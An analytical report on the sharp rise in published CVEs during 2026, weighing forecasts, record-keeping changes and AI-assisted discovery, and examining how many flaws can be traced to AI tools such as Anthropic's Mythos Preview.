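Epoch AI's analysis ends in July, but two of the largest vendors were still disclosing vulnerabilities at a very high rate in October. Microsoft patched a record 1,413 that month (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*). Oracle's October update covered 1,209 CVEs, 95 of them critical (Kovacs, 2026, *Oracle Patches Over 1,200 Vulnerabilities With October 2026 CPU*). These totals include flaws of every severity, so they can't be added directly to Epoch AI's series.

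The group has so few organisations that one company's release can substantially change the monthly total. Oracle patched 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July update, according to Carrier Management (2026). Not all of them would have been serious or new to the CVE list that month, but the notable organisations' total rose by only about 950 between June and July, so Oracle could account for much of the increase.

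### All CNAs

The series for all CNAs is smoother and runs to the end of November. The shares in the table are calculated from Epoch AI's monthly counts as of 5 December 2026.

| Month | All CVEs | Serious CVEs | Serious share | No usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 3,009 | 1,245 | 41% | 2% |
| December 2025 | 5,432 | 2,227 | 41% | 13% |
| January 2026 | 4,275 | 2,035 | 48% | 4% |
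| February 2026 | 4,417 | 1,905 | 43% | 4% |
| March 2026 | 5,923 | 2,926 | 49% | 2% |
| April 2026 | 5,649 | 2,561 | 45% | 4% |
| May 2026 | 6,824 | 3,247 | 48% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 7,815 | 4,125 | 53% | 3% |
| July 2026 | 9,756 | 5,421 | 56% | 4% |
| August 2026 | 12,252 | 7,045 | 58% | 6% |
| September 2026 | 14,922 | 7,748 | 52% | 9% |
| October 2026 | 17,001 | 8,492 | 50% | 5% |
| November 2026 | 17,223 | 7,995 | 46% | 9% |

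The size of the rise depends heavily on the baseline. November 2026 had 6.4 times as many serious CVEs as November 2025, but that comparison exaggerates the rise because November 2025 had fewer than any month since September 2024. Compared with the 2025 monthly average of 1,634, the November 2026 count was 4.9 times as high. Comparing September through November of each year, which reduces the effect of any one unusual month, gives a multiple of 5.3.

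March 2026 is an awkward baseline because its 2,926 serious CVEs were already a record, 28% above the previous high of 2,291 in May 2024. The count fell in April, then climbed every month until October, and by November it was 2.7 times the March figure. The March record came before Mythos Preview was announced, and early access for Glasswing partners could explain only part of it, so it is hard to credit the whole rise to the model.

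The rise is steepest among the large vendors but extends well beyond them. Poleg's 20 organisations published about 26% of all serious CVEs in July 2025 and 44% in July 2026. The number they published grew 5.5-fold over that year, while the number from everyone else grew about 2.5-fold, from roughly 1,230 to 3,060. These growth figures are approximate because they combine Poleg's data with Epoch AI's, but the difference between them is large.

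### More flaws or worse ones

About 87% of the increase in serious CVEs between November 2025 and November 2026 came from organisations publishing more CVEs in total, and the rest came from a larger share of them getting high scores. If the serious share had stayed at its November 2025 level of 41%, the 17,223 CVEs published in November 2026 would still have included about 7,130 serious ones. The share fell from 49% to 46% between March and November 2026.

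The share rose in the summer, reaching 58% in August. Critical CVEs made up 15% of that month's total, compared with 8% in both Novembers. At March's share, August would have had about 6,050 serious CVEs, some 1,000 fewer than it did. Large vendors may have submitted their worst findings first, or scorers may have rated flaws as more severe for a while. The monthly totals don't show which explanation is right, but either way August is weak evidence that the typical flaw is getting more severe.

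### Incomplete months and missing scores

A chart that includes the current, incomplete month nearly always appears to end in a fall. On 21 November, Epoch AI's table showed 5,986 serious CVEs for the month so far, 30% below October's total. The full November count was 6% below October's. Poleg leaves out the current month for this reason.

Scaling up a partial month's count is more reliable for total CVEs than for serious ones. By 21 November, CNAs had published 12,087 CVEs, which scales to 17,267 for a 30-day month, almost the same as the actual total. The same calculation gives 8,551 serious CVEs, about 7% too many.

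Missing scores explain part of that error. On 21 November, 5% of the month's records had no usable score. Of the records added to the table over the next two weeks, 18% had none, as did 19% of those from the first five days of December. A record with no score can't count as serious, so the newest weeks appear to have fewer serious vulnerabilities than they do.

Some of these records will get scores later, but many can go months without one. September still had 1,360 unscored records on 5 December, one fewer than two weeks earlier. These gaps make it unclear whether the rise has stopped. November had 497 fewer CVEs scored as serious than October, but 627 more unscored records. If unscored records are serious as often as scored ones, October had about 8,950 serious CVEs and November about 8,750, a difference too small to call a decline.

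The problem is much worse in older data. In 2022, 41% of records had no usable score, compared with 6% in 2025. NVD often scored these flaws in its own database, but Epoch AI's count relies on scores in the CVE records themselves. The count of serious CVEs therefore exaggerates growth before 2024. It was 421 in June 2022, when 1,200 of 1,973 records were unscored, and 1,222 in June 2024, when only 151 of 3,075 were. If the unscored records of June 2022 were serious as often as the scored ones, the true number that month was about 1,070, and serious CVEs rose by only 14% over the two years instead of almost tripling. A count of all CVEs is the safer guide to the years before 2024.

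### Inflated severity

An AI model that reports a flaw usually also proposes a severity rating, which tends to be too high. Help Net Security reports that Echo took the first 27 of Mythos Preview's open-source findings to receive CVEs and compared the model's ratings with those from independent scoring and the affected maintainers.

| Severity | Mythos Preview's rating | Rating after review |
|---|---|---|
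| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Reviewers kept only one of the eight critical ratings. In total, they changed 14 of the 27 ratings. The model had rated 13 of those flaws too high and one, in the command-line tool jq, too low. The number of high ratings barely changed because reviewers lowered some flaws from critical to high and others from high to a lower rating.

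Such errors are large because a CVSS score is calculated from a short list of multiple-choice answers, so it moves in jumps. Under version 3.1, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet take full control of a program typically scores 9.8. If the attacker first needs an ordinary account, the score drops to 8.8, and if the attacker needs an administrator's account, it drops to 7.2. If an attacker with an administrator's account can only read data, the score is 4.9. These jumps make some scores much more common than others. *Vulnerability Insights*, from the security company Deepinfo, lists 25,997 CVEs with a score of 8.8 and only 424 with 8.9.

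Mythos Preview seems to have misjudged mainly what an attacker would already need. It rated a flaw in Temporal Server, which manages long-running tasks, as critical. The maintainers scored it 2.3, or low, because an attacker would need a privileged internal credential and could affect only tasks they knew about. The model also rated a flaw in the storage system MinIO as critical. An outside security firm lowered the rating to high and MinIO settled on medium, because the attack requires a credential with full control of the system and gives only read access. A model can't easily tell from source code who normally holds such credentials.

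The model's rating affects CVE counts only if it is published in the CVE record. Epoch AI uses the CNA's score, and in these 27 cases people corrected the model's rating. An overloaded maintainer might instead copy the proposed rating, and since April NVD no longer routinely adds a second one. Software makers, on the other hand, have a reason to play down flaws in their own products.

The 27 cases give a rough idea of how much copying could inflate the count at worst. Mythos Preview rated 23 of them as serious, and 17 remained so after review. If every serious CVE in November 2026 came from a model with the same tendency and no CNA corrected any of them, the true number would be about 5,900 instead of 7,995, still twice March's uncorrected count. Inflation on this scale could not explain the rise, although 27 is a small sample and other models may be worse. Copying could inflate the count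 of critical CVEs much more, since by the same measure seven out of eight would lose that rating.

The steady share of serious vulnerabilities is only weak evidence against inflated severity ratings. The share could stay the same even if AI tools mostly found mild flaws and overstated their severity.

A stricter definition of severity gives much smaller numbers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) uses Google's own risk ratings. A flaw is high-risk if an attacker could exploit it without overcoming a major obstacle and the exploit would have a notable, direct effect on security. Google also expects such an exploit to work reliably, typically on a wide scale. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August,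 about 3% of that month's disclosures. Epoch AI counted 7,045 serious CVEs in August, twenty times as many.

Over those seven months, the number of flaws Google rates as high-risk grew 2.7-fold, and the number of serious CVEs grew 3.5-fold. Google attributes the increase in its count to a wider range of affected vendors and to vendors disclosing many flaws at once. But treating every serious CVE as an emergency for whoever runs the software would overstate the problem many times over.

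### Why trackers disagree

Organisations that count CVEs, or disclosures more broadly, rarely get the same totals.

| Period | Another tracker's count | Epoch AI's count |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | Deepinfo: 49,972 | 47,801 |
| January 2026 | Google: 5,045 | 4,275 |
| August 2026 | Google: 10,740 | 12,252 |
| January to July 2026 | NVD, by 27 July: 45,207 | 44,659 by the end of July |

NVD's and Deepinfo's counts are within about 5% of Epoch AI's, which is close enough for most purposes. One possible reason for the gap is how each tracker treats records that a CNA later rejects. Records do drop out, since Epoch AI's October total fell by three between 21 November and 5 December.

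The disagreement with Google is a bigger problem because it changes direction. Greig (2026), in *Google*, gives the monthly figures from Google's report, which start 18% above Epoch AI's in January and end 12% below them in August. Disclosures grew 2.1-fold over that period by Google's count and 2.9-fold by Epoch AI's. A constant difference in coverage would not affect the growth rate, so the two must differ in something that changed during the year, such as how they date a disclosure or which publishers they include. Both counts show a steep rise, but anyone quoting a growth rate should use one tracker throughout and name it.

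Greig cites a US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency figure of more than 67,000 new CVEs in 2026 by late September. This fits well with Epoch AI's monthly counts, which add up to about 57,000 by the end of August and 72,000 by the end of September.

In November the year's total passed 100,000 for the first time. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported this on 18 November. Epoch AI's table showed 100,928 on 21 November and, at that month's pace of almost 600 a day, would have passed 100,000 a day or two earlier. By the end of November the total was 106,057, or 2.2 times the total for all of 2025.

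## Comparing the rise with what was expected without AI

CVE publication grew every year from 2020 to 2025, so many of the 2026 records would have appeared even if nobody had searched for flaws with an AI model. To work out how many AI added, an analyst has to estimate how many CVEs the CNAs would have published anyway (the counterfactual) and subtract that from the actual count. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so the result depends on the estimate as much as on the count. If the estimate for a month is 6,000 and the actual count is 10,000, the analyst attributes 4,000 CVEs to AI. If the estimate should have been 8,000, AI added only 2,000.

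"Without AI" can also mean different things. To judge the effect of Mythos Preview, an analyst should imagine the same year without it but with every older model still in use. To judge the effect of AI as a whole, the analyst also has to decide whether to count flaws in AI products, which would not exist without AI, whoever found them. Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That’s a Good Thing* (2026) lists 495 CVEs in the first half of the year for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and 445 for Oracle.

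The best available estimates are forecasts that extend past trends. Forecasters produced them to help security teams plan their workload and did not try to isolate the effect of AI.

### What forecasters expected

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, publishes a CVE forecast every year. In February 2026, FIRST (2026) predicted a median of 59,427 CVEs for the year, with a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, or from about half the median to about twice the median.

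FIRST's forecast for 2025 was off by only about 7.5%, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). For 2026, FIRST switched to a model designed to capture the range of possible outcomes, even if that made its single best guess somewhat less accurate. Computer Weekly (2026) reported that FIRST considered a total of 70,000 to 100,000 disclosed vulnerabilities entirely possible.

In Epoch AI's data, the year's total passed the February forecast's median in early September and reached 109,348 by 5 December. At November's pace, it will pass the top of the forecast interval around 20 December. If totals above and below the interval are equally likely, a total that high should occur about one year in twenty.

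In June FIRST raised its forecast to about 66,000, 11% more than its February forecast of 59,427. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, also reported that publication was running 46.3% above the earlier projection, but that percentage is based on a different February number. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Jerry Gamblin (2026), a member of FIRST's forecasting team, gives FIRST's original forecast as 43,757, the sum of twelve separate monthly forecasts.

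Monthly medians can add up to less than the annual median when unusually high monthly counts are more likely than unusually low ones. Suppose every month has a one-in-four chance of 10,000 CVEs and otherwise has 3,500. The median for each month is 3,500, so the twelve medians add up to 42,000. But a typical year has three months with 10,000 CVEs and nine with 3,500, for a total of 61,500. This may explain most of the gap between 43,757 and 59,427, although FIRST may also have used a different model for the months.

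The size of the overshoot in early 2026 depends on which of the two numbers is used. CNAs published 20,293 CVEs from January to April by Gamblin's count, 46% more than the 13,873 in the monthly forecasts. If the annual median is divided among the months in the same proportions, it implies about 18,840 for those four months, and the overshoot is only 8%. The lower baseline is also odd because its total of 43,757 would have been a fall of more than 8% from 2025, while FIRST's own announcement said 2026 would be the first year above 50,000.

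### GitHub, VulnCheck and the first four months

On a page dated 5 May, Gamblin argues that the early excess came mostly from changes in record-keeping. The page compares what the main publishers issued from January to April in 2025 and 2026.

| Publisher | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub (for open-source projects) | 785 | 4,313 | +3,528 |
| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 | +811 |
| VulDB | 1,419 | 2,210 | +791 |
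| Linux | 804 | 1,022 | +218 |
| Chrome | 52 | 252 | +200 |
| Mozilla | 73 | 176 | +103 |
| MITRE | 1,823 | 1,293 | −530 |
| Patchstack | 3,219 | 1,828 | −1,391 |

GitHub hosts much of the world's open-source code and issues CVEs for projects there, separately from the CVEs for its own products. Gamblin attributes GitHub's increase to a larger staff and a campaign to give CVE identifiers to old flaws that GitHub had already published under its own numbering. VulnCheck had started assigning CVEs to flaws that no other CNA had claimed. In both cases the count can rise without anyone finding more flaws.

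GitHub and VulnCheck together added 4,339 CVEs, about two thirds of the 6,420 by which the total exceeded the monthly forecasts. The forecasts were about 2,070 below the 15,941 CVEs that Epoch AI counted in the first four months of 2025. The remaining 4,350 or so of the excess was growth over the previous year, and it nearly equals what the two publishers added. Gamblin calls the overshoot "almost entirely explained" by them, which seems too strong for the full 6,420 but fits the growth over 2025.

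That match is partly a coincidence, because decreases in CVEs from MITRE and Patchstack, which covers WordPress plugins, cancelled out increases from VulDB, Linux, Chrome and elsewhere. Still, Gamblin was right that the two publishers he pointed to could account for an increase as large as the whole net growth up to April.

It is less clear that GitHub's increase was mostly backfill. Gamblin does not say how many of GitHub's 4,313 records described old advisories. AppSec Adventures' *The First CVE Wave* (2026), which summarizes a VulnCheck analysis, reports that GitHub confirmed its increase was spread across many reporters and projects. This rules out one prolific source, but a backfill would also cover many projects. The VulnCheck analysis, *Signs That AI-Assisted Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping Disclosure Volumes*, gives more weight to increases in software makers' CVEs. By mid-May,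 Chrome's CVEs were up 563% on the year before, VMware's 181% and Apache's 170%. A backfill at GitHub can't explain those rises, although at that point they were small in absolute terms.

In May, Gamblin explained the data up to 30 April mainly through GitHub and VulnCheck. He and Éireann Leverett gave AI more weight in FIRST's June update, although its forecast used the same data. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes their explanation as a combination of AI-assisted discovery, CNAs clearing their backlogs, more GitHub advisories and a growing amount of software. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributed the increase in the same forecast mostly to AI.

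### Does that explanation survive the second half of the year?

Nobody seems to have published a full breakdown by CNA for the later months, but the partial counts are enough to test the record-keeping explanation.

In May and June, CNAs published 14,639 CVEs, about 3,800 more than Gamblin's revised forecast for those months. Linux and Chrome could account for about half of that excess. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer who posts as gregkh (2026), listed about 2,300 CVEs for Linux and 1,584 for Chrome in the first half of the year. Subtracting Gamblin's January-to-April figures from those totals leaves about 640 a month for Linux in May and June, up from about 260, and about 670 a month for Chrome, up from 63. If both had kept their earlier pace, CNAs would have published about 2,000 fewer CVEs in those two months. These figures are rough because Kroah-Hartman counts by product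 and Gamblin by publisher.

The July data point the same way. The 20 organisations tracked by Poleg (2026), in *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard*, published 1,930 more serious CVEs than in July 2025, about half of the increase across all CNAs. They do not include VulnCheck or GitHub's service for open-source projects. noze's *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days* (2026) describes some of that month's largest batches: 432 from Linux on 19 and 20 July, 570 from Microsoft in one monthly release and 1,235 from Oracle in one quarterly update. (Carrier Management's figure of 1,449 for Oracle may count patches, several of which can address one flaw.)

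Software vendors kept releasing large batches of fixes in the autumn. Microsoft's and Oracle's October releases together covered more than 2,600 flaws, and CESNET's *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities* (2026) lists 318 fixes from the software company Atlassian and 204 in Chrome in November.

GitHub and VulnCheck could account for the later totals by themselves only if they had published far more CVEs than expected. In May, Gamblin expected them to publish about 1,350 a month between them for the rest of the year. To account for all of November's excess over his forecast, they would have needed to publish about 13,000 that month, or three quarters of all CVEs. GitHub may well have published far more than Gamblin expected, but at least some of its later growth probably came from new reports. Evans (2026), in *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*,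 writes that researchers are using the site's private reporting channel, where people tell maintainers about flaws before they are public, "at record scale".

The record-keeping explanation therefore works fairly well up to April but fails as the main explanation afterwards. AI could explain the later rise, but so could a change in which flaws vendors report. Kroah-Hartman writes that vendors such as Apple and Microsoft request CVEs only for flaws they consider severe, while open-source projects have to report everything because they can't know how people use their code. If a vendor began to report its milder flaws too, its count would rise even if it found no more flaws than before. This would do less to explain Poleg's figures, which include only high and critical flaws.

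### One publisher at a time

In July, the security data company Empirical Security tried to find an AI effect with a statistical model. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* fits a segmented Poisson model to monthly CVE counts since 2017. A Poisson model is a standard choice for counts, and "segmented" means that the growth rate can change at a breakpoint. In its simplest form, such a model is:

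log(expected CVEs in month t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T)

Here *a* sets the starting level, *b* is the growth rate before the breakpoint *T*, and *c* is the change in that rate after it. If *b* and *c* are both 0.01, publication grows by about 1% a month before the breakpoint and about 2% a month afterwards. Empirical Security compared models with the Bayesian Information Criterion, which rewards a close fit but penalises extra parameters.

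For all CNAs together, the best breakpoint was October 2022, before AI models could have had much effect. Using a flat baseline would therefore count growth that was already under way as an effect of AI.

Empirical Security then examined each of the 100 most prolific CNAs and found a measurable recent acceleration in publication at only 24. At the others, publication held steady, declined or, as with VulnCheck, had been accelerating since the CNA began. This fits Gamblin's view that VulnCheck's growth was not a response to a flood of AI reports. However, the two analyses are not independent, because Gamblin also works at Empirical Security.

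The figure of 24 in 100 suggests that AI had not affected every publisher by the summer, but it counts all 100 CNAs equally, so the 24 could have produced most of the growth in CVEs. The method also works poorly for CNAs that publish irregularly. Empirical Security names Oracle, which issues its updates quarterly, as a poor fit for a monthly model, and Oracle's July update was among the largest of the year. With only a few months of data after April, the model could also have missed increases at many smaller CNAs.

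The study also came out before the steepest part of the rise. Total publication grew by about 17% a month between April and November, up from roughly 2% a month between late 2022 and 2025. Rerunning the analysis on data to the end of November would almost certainly find a new breakpoint in 2026, and the number of accelerating CNAs would better show how far the change had spread.

In a footnote, Empirical Security criticises analysts who pick a set of CNAs, add them together and declare that AI caused the spike. It names nobody, but the description resembles *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026), the Epoch AI analysis that reported a 3.5-fold jump among notable organisations after the Mythos Preview announcement. Epoch AI limited its breakdown to some CNAs to avoid noisy sources and keep the data manageable.

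Its selection criteria do not refer to growth in 2026, so the organisations were not cherry-picked in the usual sense. The cherry-picking objection is stronger against conclusions about the whole industry, because many of the chosen organisations had early access to Mythos Preview. To isolate the model's effect, an analyst would also need a similar group without access. Such a group would have been hard to find by mid-2026, since nearly any software maker could use some AI tool to search for flaws.

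### How much November leaves unexplained

In May, Gamblin forecast 5,593 CVEs for November. CNAs published 17,223, which is 11,630 more than forecast. That difference includes the effects of everything that changed after April. The table compares it with the differences from other possible baselines.

| Baseline for November 2026 | Expected CVEs | Left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Count for November 2025 | 3,009 | 14,214 |
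| FIRST's monthly forecast, February | 3,520 | 13,703 |
| Gamblin's forecast, May | 5,593 | 11,630 |
| Growth from late 2022 to 2025, continued | about 5,600 | about 11,600 |
| Top of FIRST's annual interval, divided by 12 | 9,806 | 7,417 |

The November 2025 count is the worst of these baselines because that month's low total had little to do with how many flaws people were finding. *November CVEs Fell 25% YoY, Driven by Slowdowns at Major CNAs* (Gooding, 2025) links it to slowdowns at a few large publishers, including Patchstack, which was in the middle of an internal migration.

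Gamblin's May forecast is more useful because it used data to the end of April, so it already allows for the jump in GitHub's and VulnCheck's output and the growth in the number of CNAs up to that point. Zero Day Clock (2026), a public tracker of vulnerabilities, lists wider access to CVE numbering as one reason for the long-term rise. Simply extending the average growth of 2022 to 2025, about 29% a year, gives almost the same figure for November as Gamblin's forecast.

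Ordinary forecasting error is very unlikely to explain the November gap of 11,630. According to Socket's *New CVE Forecasting Tool Predicts 47,000 Disclosures in 2025* (2025), the worst monthly miss by one set of models in the first half of 2025 was 466. That figure somewhat understates the likely error in a forecast for November, because Socket published it after those months were over and November was seven months ahead of Gamblin's data, but the November gap is 25 times as large.

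The 11,630 is still not an estimate of AI's share, for several reasons:

- It combines every new cause. These include AI, but also later changes in staffing, CNA membership, reporting policy and the amount of software in use.
- It is a net figure. If another publisher slowed down after April, as Patchstack had earlier, the new causes must have added more than 11,630.
- The baseline already contains some AI discoveries. Mozilla, for example, fixed flaws that Claude had found before the end of April, and the forecast extends whatever effect AI had by then.
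- People would have found some of the same flaws anyway, perhaps in the same month, so even a complete list of flaws found by AI would not give the number it added.

AI can also raise the count without finding anything, because CNAs use it to draft CVE records.

Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, quotes Josh Bressers of VulnCheck as saying that AI-driven searching accounts for "a majority of what we're seeing". If he means a majority of all CVEs, AI would have to account for at least 8,612 of November's total, which is about three quarters of the 11,630 gap between the actual and expected totals, or somewhat less if the baseline already includes many AI discoveries. If he means a majority of the rise, about half of the gap would be enough. Both claims are plausible, but the totals can't confirm either one.

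### People limit how fast the count can rise

The number of published CVEs also depends on how many reports people can check. At the CVE Program's public forum on AI-enabled discovery on 30 July, Ben Edwards of Empirical Security said that findings must still pass through human review and coordination before they become CVEs, according to the meeting notes (CVE Program, 2026).

Participants described review falling behind. Some said incoming reports had risen tenfold or more, and others described publishing backlogs and delays in issuing CVEs. Daniel Larson of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said overloaded suppliers might struggle to validate findings within the expected disclosure period. These accounts come from people who chose to attend, and a minority had seen no meaningful change. But they fit the CVE totals, which rose much less than reports did at some organisations. The July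 count was 2.6 times that of July 2025.

When review capacity is limited, the number of published CVEs can change at a different rate from the number of reports. Suppose a company's staff can check 200 reports a month and half of all reports are valid. At first 150 reports arrive each month, and the company publishes 75 CVEs. Then AI tools raise the number of reports tenfold, to 1,500. The staff can still check only 200, so the company publishes 100 CVEs a month, a third more than before, and 1,300 more reports join the queue every month. If the company later hires enough people to check 600 reports a month, it will publish three times as many CVEs, 300 a month, although no model has improved.

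Some of the CNAs that showed no acceleration in Empirical Security's study may have been working at full capacity. Capacity limits may also have affected the monthly pattern for the whole industry. Part of the autumn rise could come from CNAs adding staff or automating their work to clear reports that had arrived in the spring. If so, monthly growth in CVEs would be a poor guide to how quickly AI models were improving.

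Poor reports also take time to check, and they add no CVEs. Participants complained of duplicates, false positives and polished submissions that turned out not to describe vulnerabilities. Ken Williams of Broadcom noted that a company may find a flaw itself and then receive the same finding from outsiders months later. Many weak AI reports can therefore delay the publication of flaws that people found without AI.

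Participants said AI also helped them reproduce flaws, analyse reports and write CVE records, though open-source maintainers tended to report little reduction in manual work. Where AI does speed up this work, a CNA can publish more of the flaws already in its queue, including those that people found.

The queues could also keep publication high for some time after discovery slows. For example, Anthropic's backlog of valid but unreported findings could produce CVEs months after a model found the flaws.

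## Tracing individual vulnerabilities to AI

Forecasts leave about 11,600 of November's CVEs unexplained and can't show how many of those were found with AI. Another approach is to check each record and count the flaws found with an AI model. This doesn't require a baseline, but it works only when the record describes how the flaw was found, and most CVE records don't.

### What a record shows about the finder

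The credits field in a record is optional, and a CNA that fills it in does not have to mention software, although the format lets it credit a tool instead of a person. VulnCheck warns that credits are not standardized and depend on how each CNA fills in the field.

In April VulnCheck traced 40 records to Anthropic, and the wording of their credits varies a good deal. The credits for 28 Firefox flaws name seven people "using Claude from Anthropic". Nine other credits name Calif.io, an independent security firm, "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". The credit for one flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL lists only "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic". The credit for a flaw in OpenSSL, another encryption library, lists two researchers at AISLE and one at Anthropic but doesn't mention AI, although both companies use AI models to search for flaws. None of the 40 credits gives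 a model version, so readers can't tell which flaws were found with Mythos Preview and which with Opus 4.6.

An outside researcher can also rely heavily on a model without the record showing it. Naveen Sunkavally of the security company Horizon3.ai found a flaw in Apache's ActiveMQ, which passes messages between programs. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck quotes him describing the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human". The flaw is not among VulnCheck's 40, and anyone wanting to count it would have had to come across Sunkavally's own account. When a company's staff find a flaw in their own product, there may be no outsider to credit.

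The extent of AI involvement also varies. A model may find the flaw, write the input that triggers it, or only edit the report on a flaw that a person found. Even a complete list of "AI-assisted" CVEs would mix these cases.

### VulnCheck's counts

Garrity began by searching the whole CVE list for the word "Anthropic" and reading all 75 matching records. Thirty-five described flaws in Anthropic's own tools, such as Claude Code, or in other companies' add-ons for them. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or people working with them.

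Only one of the 40, the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found and exploited, could be tied to Project Glasswing. Its credit reads "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic", so Garrity had to rely on Anthropic's own account for the link to Glasswing. Thirty of the 40 records, including FreeBSD's on 26 March, came out before the programme's public launch, so the April count mostly measured Anthropic's earlier work with Opus 4.6.

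Garrity then widened the search to GitHub advisories, changes to the Linux kernel and Anthropic's public ledger of findings, and checked advisories by hand for anything missed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 442 CVEs as of 9 November, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published that year. Cornelißen reports a VulnCheck total of 100,222 four days later. That is a rise of about 6,800, but a pace of about 600 a day would add only about 2,400. With either total, Anthropic's share is between 0.4% and 0.5%.

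Other counts use different rules. *The AI Vulnerability Storm, Detailed* (2026), by Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source components, covers every AI tool and counts a CVE if the record, the software maker's advisory or an authoritative post about the flaw credits AI. In July, The Next Web (2026) reported VulnCheck's count of the entries in Anthropic's ledger that had become CVEs.

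| Count | What it includes | CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, mid-April | Records that credit Anthropic or its collaborators | 40 |
| Sonatype, to 22 April | Flaws publicly credited to any AI tool | 60–65 |
| VulnCheck, July | Entries in Anthropic's ledger that became CVEs | 126 |
| Anthropic's dashboard, 2 November | CVEs from Anthropic's open-source scanning | 230 |
| VulnCheck, 9 November | Anything traceable to Anthropic, from several sources | 442 |

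Part of the increase in the table comes from Garrity looking in more places, so the table does not show a clean trend. Counts from different sources can also differ for the same period. Sonatype attributes about 31 CVEs to Anthropic, fewer than VulnCheck's 40 from a week earlier, and lists none of the nine wolfSSL flaws in its records.

### Why the true number is higher

Most of the partners' work doesn't appear in these counts. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the findings that Anthropic reports to open-source projects. Flaws that Microsoft or Cisco find in their own software and quietly patch aren't in Anthropic's ledger. If either company does publish a CVE, it normally does so under its own name.

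Counting CVE credits can badly understate how many flaws AI finds. By Sonatype's tally, Anthropic received credit on 22 CVEs fixed in Firefox 148, six in version 149 and only three in version 150, even though its Mythos Preview model had found 271 of the flaws fixed in version 150. Anthropic's researchers had reported the earlier flaws as outsiders, while Mozilla's own staff ran the later search.

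Mozilla's practice of grouping bugs under one CVE further obscures who found each bug. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 2 September record plans for a vote on making "one vulnerability per CVE" a requirement instead of a recommendation. If CNAs have to split their grouped records, the number of CVEs will rise without anyone finding more flaws, but it will be easier to see who found what.

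Disclosure delays also lower the count. In April Sonatype said that Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of flaws was inflated unless the number of public AI-credited CVEs rose about fifty-fold by early September. Two months after that deadline, VulnCheck could trace only about 14 times as many CVEs to Anthropic as Sonatype had in April. But Sonatype had assumed that Anthropic reported all its findings on launch day, which would have started the disclosure period for every one. Garrity calculated in September that fewer than 10% of the findings had reached a maintainer. The shortfall is therefore good evidence of slow reporting, but it reveals little about whether the flaws were real.

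In July, Anthropic was also behind on its own disclosure policy, with more than 150 findings past the deadline without any update, according to The Next Web.

The longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to report the flaw first and get the credit. In June, VulnCheck estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its backlog at its pace so far, and expected other researchers with AI tools to find many of the same flaws in the meantime. Ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 in early September to 1,670 in early November. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so some of those duplicates may be older than the dates suggest.

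Finally, a count of Anthropic's CVEs leaves out vulnerabilities found with other organisations' tools. Sonatype could trace about 26 CVEs to AISLE between January and April, while AISLE claimed more than 180, some of which may date from 2025. XBOW's system had submitted 1,060 reports to companies' bug-bounty programmes, which may have led to many fixes, but Sonatype traced only three CVEs to XBOW.

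The 0.5% figure is therefore a minimum, and probably a very low one. But Anthropic's own scanning could not explain most of the year's CVEs. Even if all of the roughly 5,100 findings it had reported to maintainers by November became separate CVEs, they would make up about 5% of the total. If AI accounts for a much larger share, most of it must come from the partners' internal work and people using other tools.

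### Does AI account for most of the rise?

Garrity's colleague Josh Bressers said AI accounts for "a majority of what we're seeing", The Register reported on 13 November. This is compatible with Garrity's figure of 0.5%, which counts only findings credited to Anthropic, because Bressers was talking about all AI tools. In August, Bressers and Garrity had discussed why the flaws found through Glasswing weren't showing up in the data on Bressers's podcast, Open Source Security (2026).

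The best evidence for Bressers's claim comes from people who receive vulnerability reports. VulnCheck accepts them, and Garrity wrote in May that many poor submissions had gradually given way to better ones while the volume stayed high. At GitHub, Madison Ficorilli found that no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of reports and no single project more than about 7%. Garrity considers better AI models the most likely explanation for such a broad increase.

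According to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), Ficorilli told a security conference in August that AI reports had often been inaccurate in the first four months of the year but had been mostly valid since. This fits the overall CVE count, which climbed steeply after April. It also makes AI a weaker explanation for GitHub's own surge between January and April.

GitHub had published 4,313 CVEs by the end of April and just over 7,000 by early August, so its monthly pace had stayed about the same or fallen slightly. Ficorilli's first-hand account is valuable, but it describes a publisher that did not drive the rise in May, June and July. Much of that rise came from large software makers, most of which have said less about how they find flaws.

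Some of those companies do confirm that they use AI. Palo Alto Networks said in the spring that it had been using Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber for over a month, and Microsoft cited its monthly security update as evidence that AI discovery "can scale". According to Greig, Google's researchers concluded that AI was "measurably changing" the pace of discovery and the types of flaw people find. None of these statements includes a count of CVEs that AI found.

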